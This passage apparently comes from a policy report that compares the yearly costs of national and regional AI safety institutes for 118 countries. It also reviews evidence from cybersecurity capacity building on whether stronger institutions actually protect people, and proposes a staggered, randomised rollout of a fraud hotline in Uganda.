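A rough calculation shows why regional institutes are attractive. It covers the 118 countries that were party to none of seven AI initiatives in 2024. It assumes 30 staff per institute and treats Galdon Clavell and Magaard's unsourced average of $10 million for an AI safety institute as a yearly budget.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Staff |
|---|---|---|
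| 118 national institutes at $10 million each | $1.18 billion | 3,540 |
| Ten regional institutes at $10 million each | $100 million | 300 |
| Ten regional institutes at $30 million each | $300 million | 900 |
| Ten at $30 million, plus a national office of five in each country at $250,000 | About $330 million | 1,490 |

If the Global Fund ever raised $3 billion, the whole sum would pay for 118 national institutes for about two and a half years, or for the last arrangement for about nine. Staff are an even tighter limit than money. Even the wealthy EU has only 36 people in the unit that evaluates general-purpose models, so it is hard to see how 118 institutes would find 3,540 evaluators.

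Ten institutes with the budget of an average national one would be too small, since each would serve about twelve countries. The $30 million version is more realistic. The participants in Barbados similarly proposed regional pools of graphics processors to give countries a basic level of computing power.

A shared regional institute would have drawbacks. A region of twelve countries may have hundreds of languages, and the institute would probably start with the most widely spoken. One bad evaluation could mislead all twelve governments. The institute could not order a clinic in Malawi to stop using a chatbot, because only Malawi's government has that power, and Malawi might not let it test models on patients' records. If the institute is in Nairobi or Johannesburg, the best specialists from smaller countries may move there, and it may put the host country's problems first.

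The small national offices in the last row are meant to limit these losses. A staff of five can collect incident reports, find fluent speakers, check that a regional result applies to the version in use and advise a minister, though they cannot examine a frontier model in depth. The offices would add only about $30 million to the total. That estimate rests on a weak assumption of $50,000 per person, which is a good salary in many of these countries but leaves nothing for offices or travel and would not match a technology company's offer.

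### Whether stronger institutions protect people

All of these plans assume that people are safer when their government has better institutions. There is some evidence on this from cybersecurity, where donors have paid for this kind of capacity building for more than a decade. Albayaydh and Flechais examine the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, which assessors have used over 120 times in more than 85 countries. The assessors hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and campaigners, and rate the country's policies, laws, training, standards and public awareness. Governments and donors use the results to decide where to spend.

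The assessments record whether institutions exist and how developed they are, but include much less about whom they reach. A country can score well on awareness because it ran a national campaign, even if few people heard it or it was in a language they don't speak. Studies of single countries suggest that laws can fail to reach people too. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a survey of 500 people and 20 interviews in Kenya, which found that data protection rules existed but were not enforced. The Kenyan office did help to stop Worldcoin's iris scans, but a regulator may manage one large case against a famous company and still be out of reach for someone whose lender has shared her contacts.

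Unequal power inside a home or workplace can also keep people from using legal protections. Researchers in China interviewed 26 migrant domestic workers and five agency staff about cameras in employers' homes, and found that the workers could not realistically use the data protection law against their employers. Equipment can also go unused even when it is available. About 38% of the world's people live within reach of mobile broadband but do not use it, for reasons such as cost and lack of skills. A regional pool of processors could sit idle if no ministry had staff who knew how to use it.

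This evidence gives donors reason to be careful about how they measure success, but it does not show that institutions are useless. Without any regulator, the domestic workers would have had no law to invoke. None of these studies compared people's losses before and after a country built a cybersecurity agency, or compared that country with a similar one that didn't. Several are small, and much of the argument rests on Albayaydh and Flechais' fieldwork in Jordan.

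Albayaydh and Flechais propose adding four cheap indicators of what reaches households to the existing assessments. For AI, a donor could go further and build a comparison into the project. If it paid for a fraud hotline, two investigators and a link to mobile-money operators in 20 Ugandan districts, it could draw lots to choose ten districts to start in the first year and start the other ten in the second. At the end of the first year, surveyors could ask victims in all 20 districts whether they had reported the fraud, how soon anyone froze the account, and how much of their money they got back.
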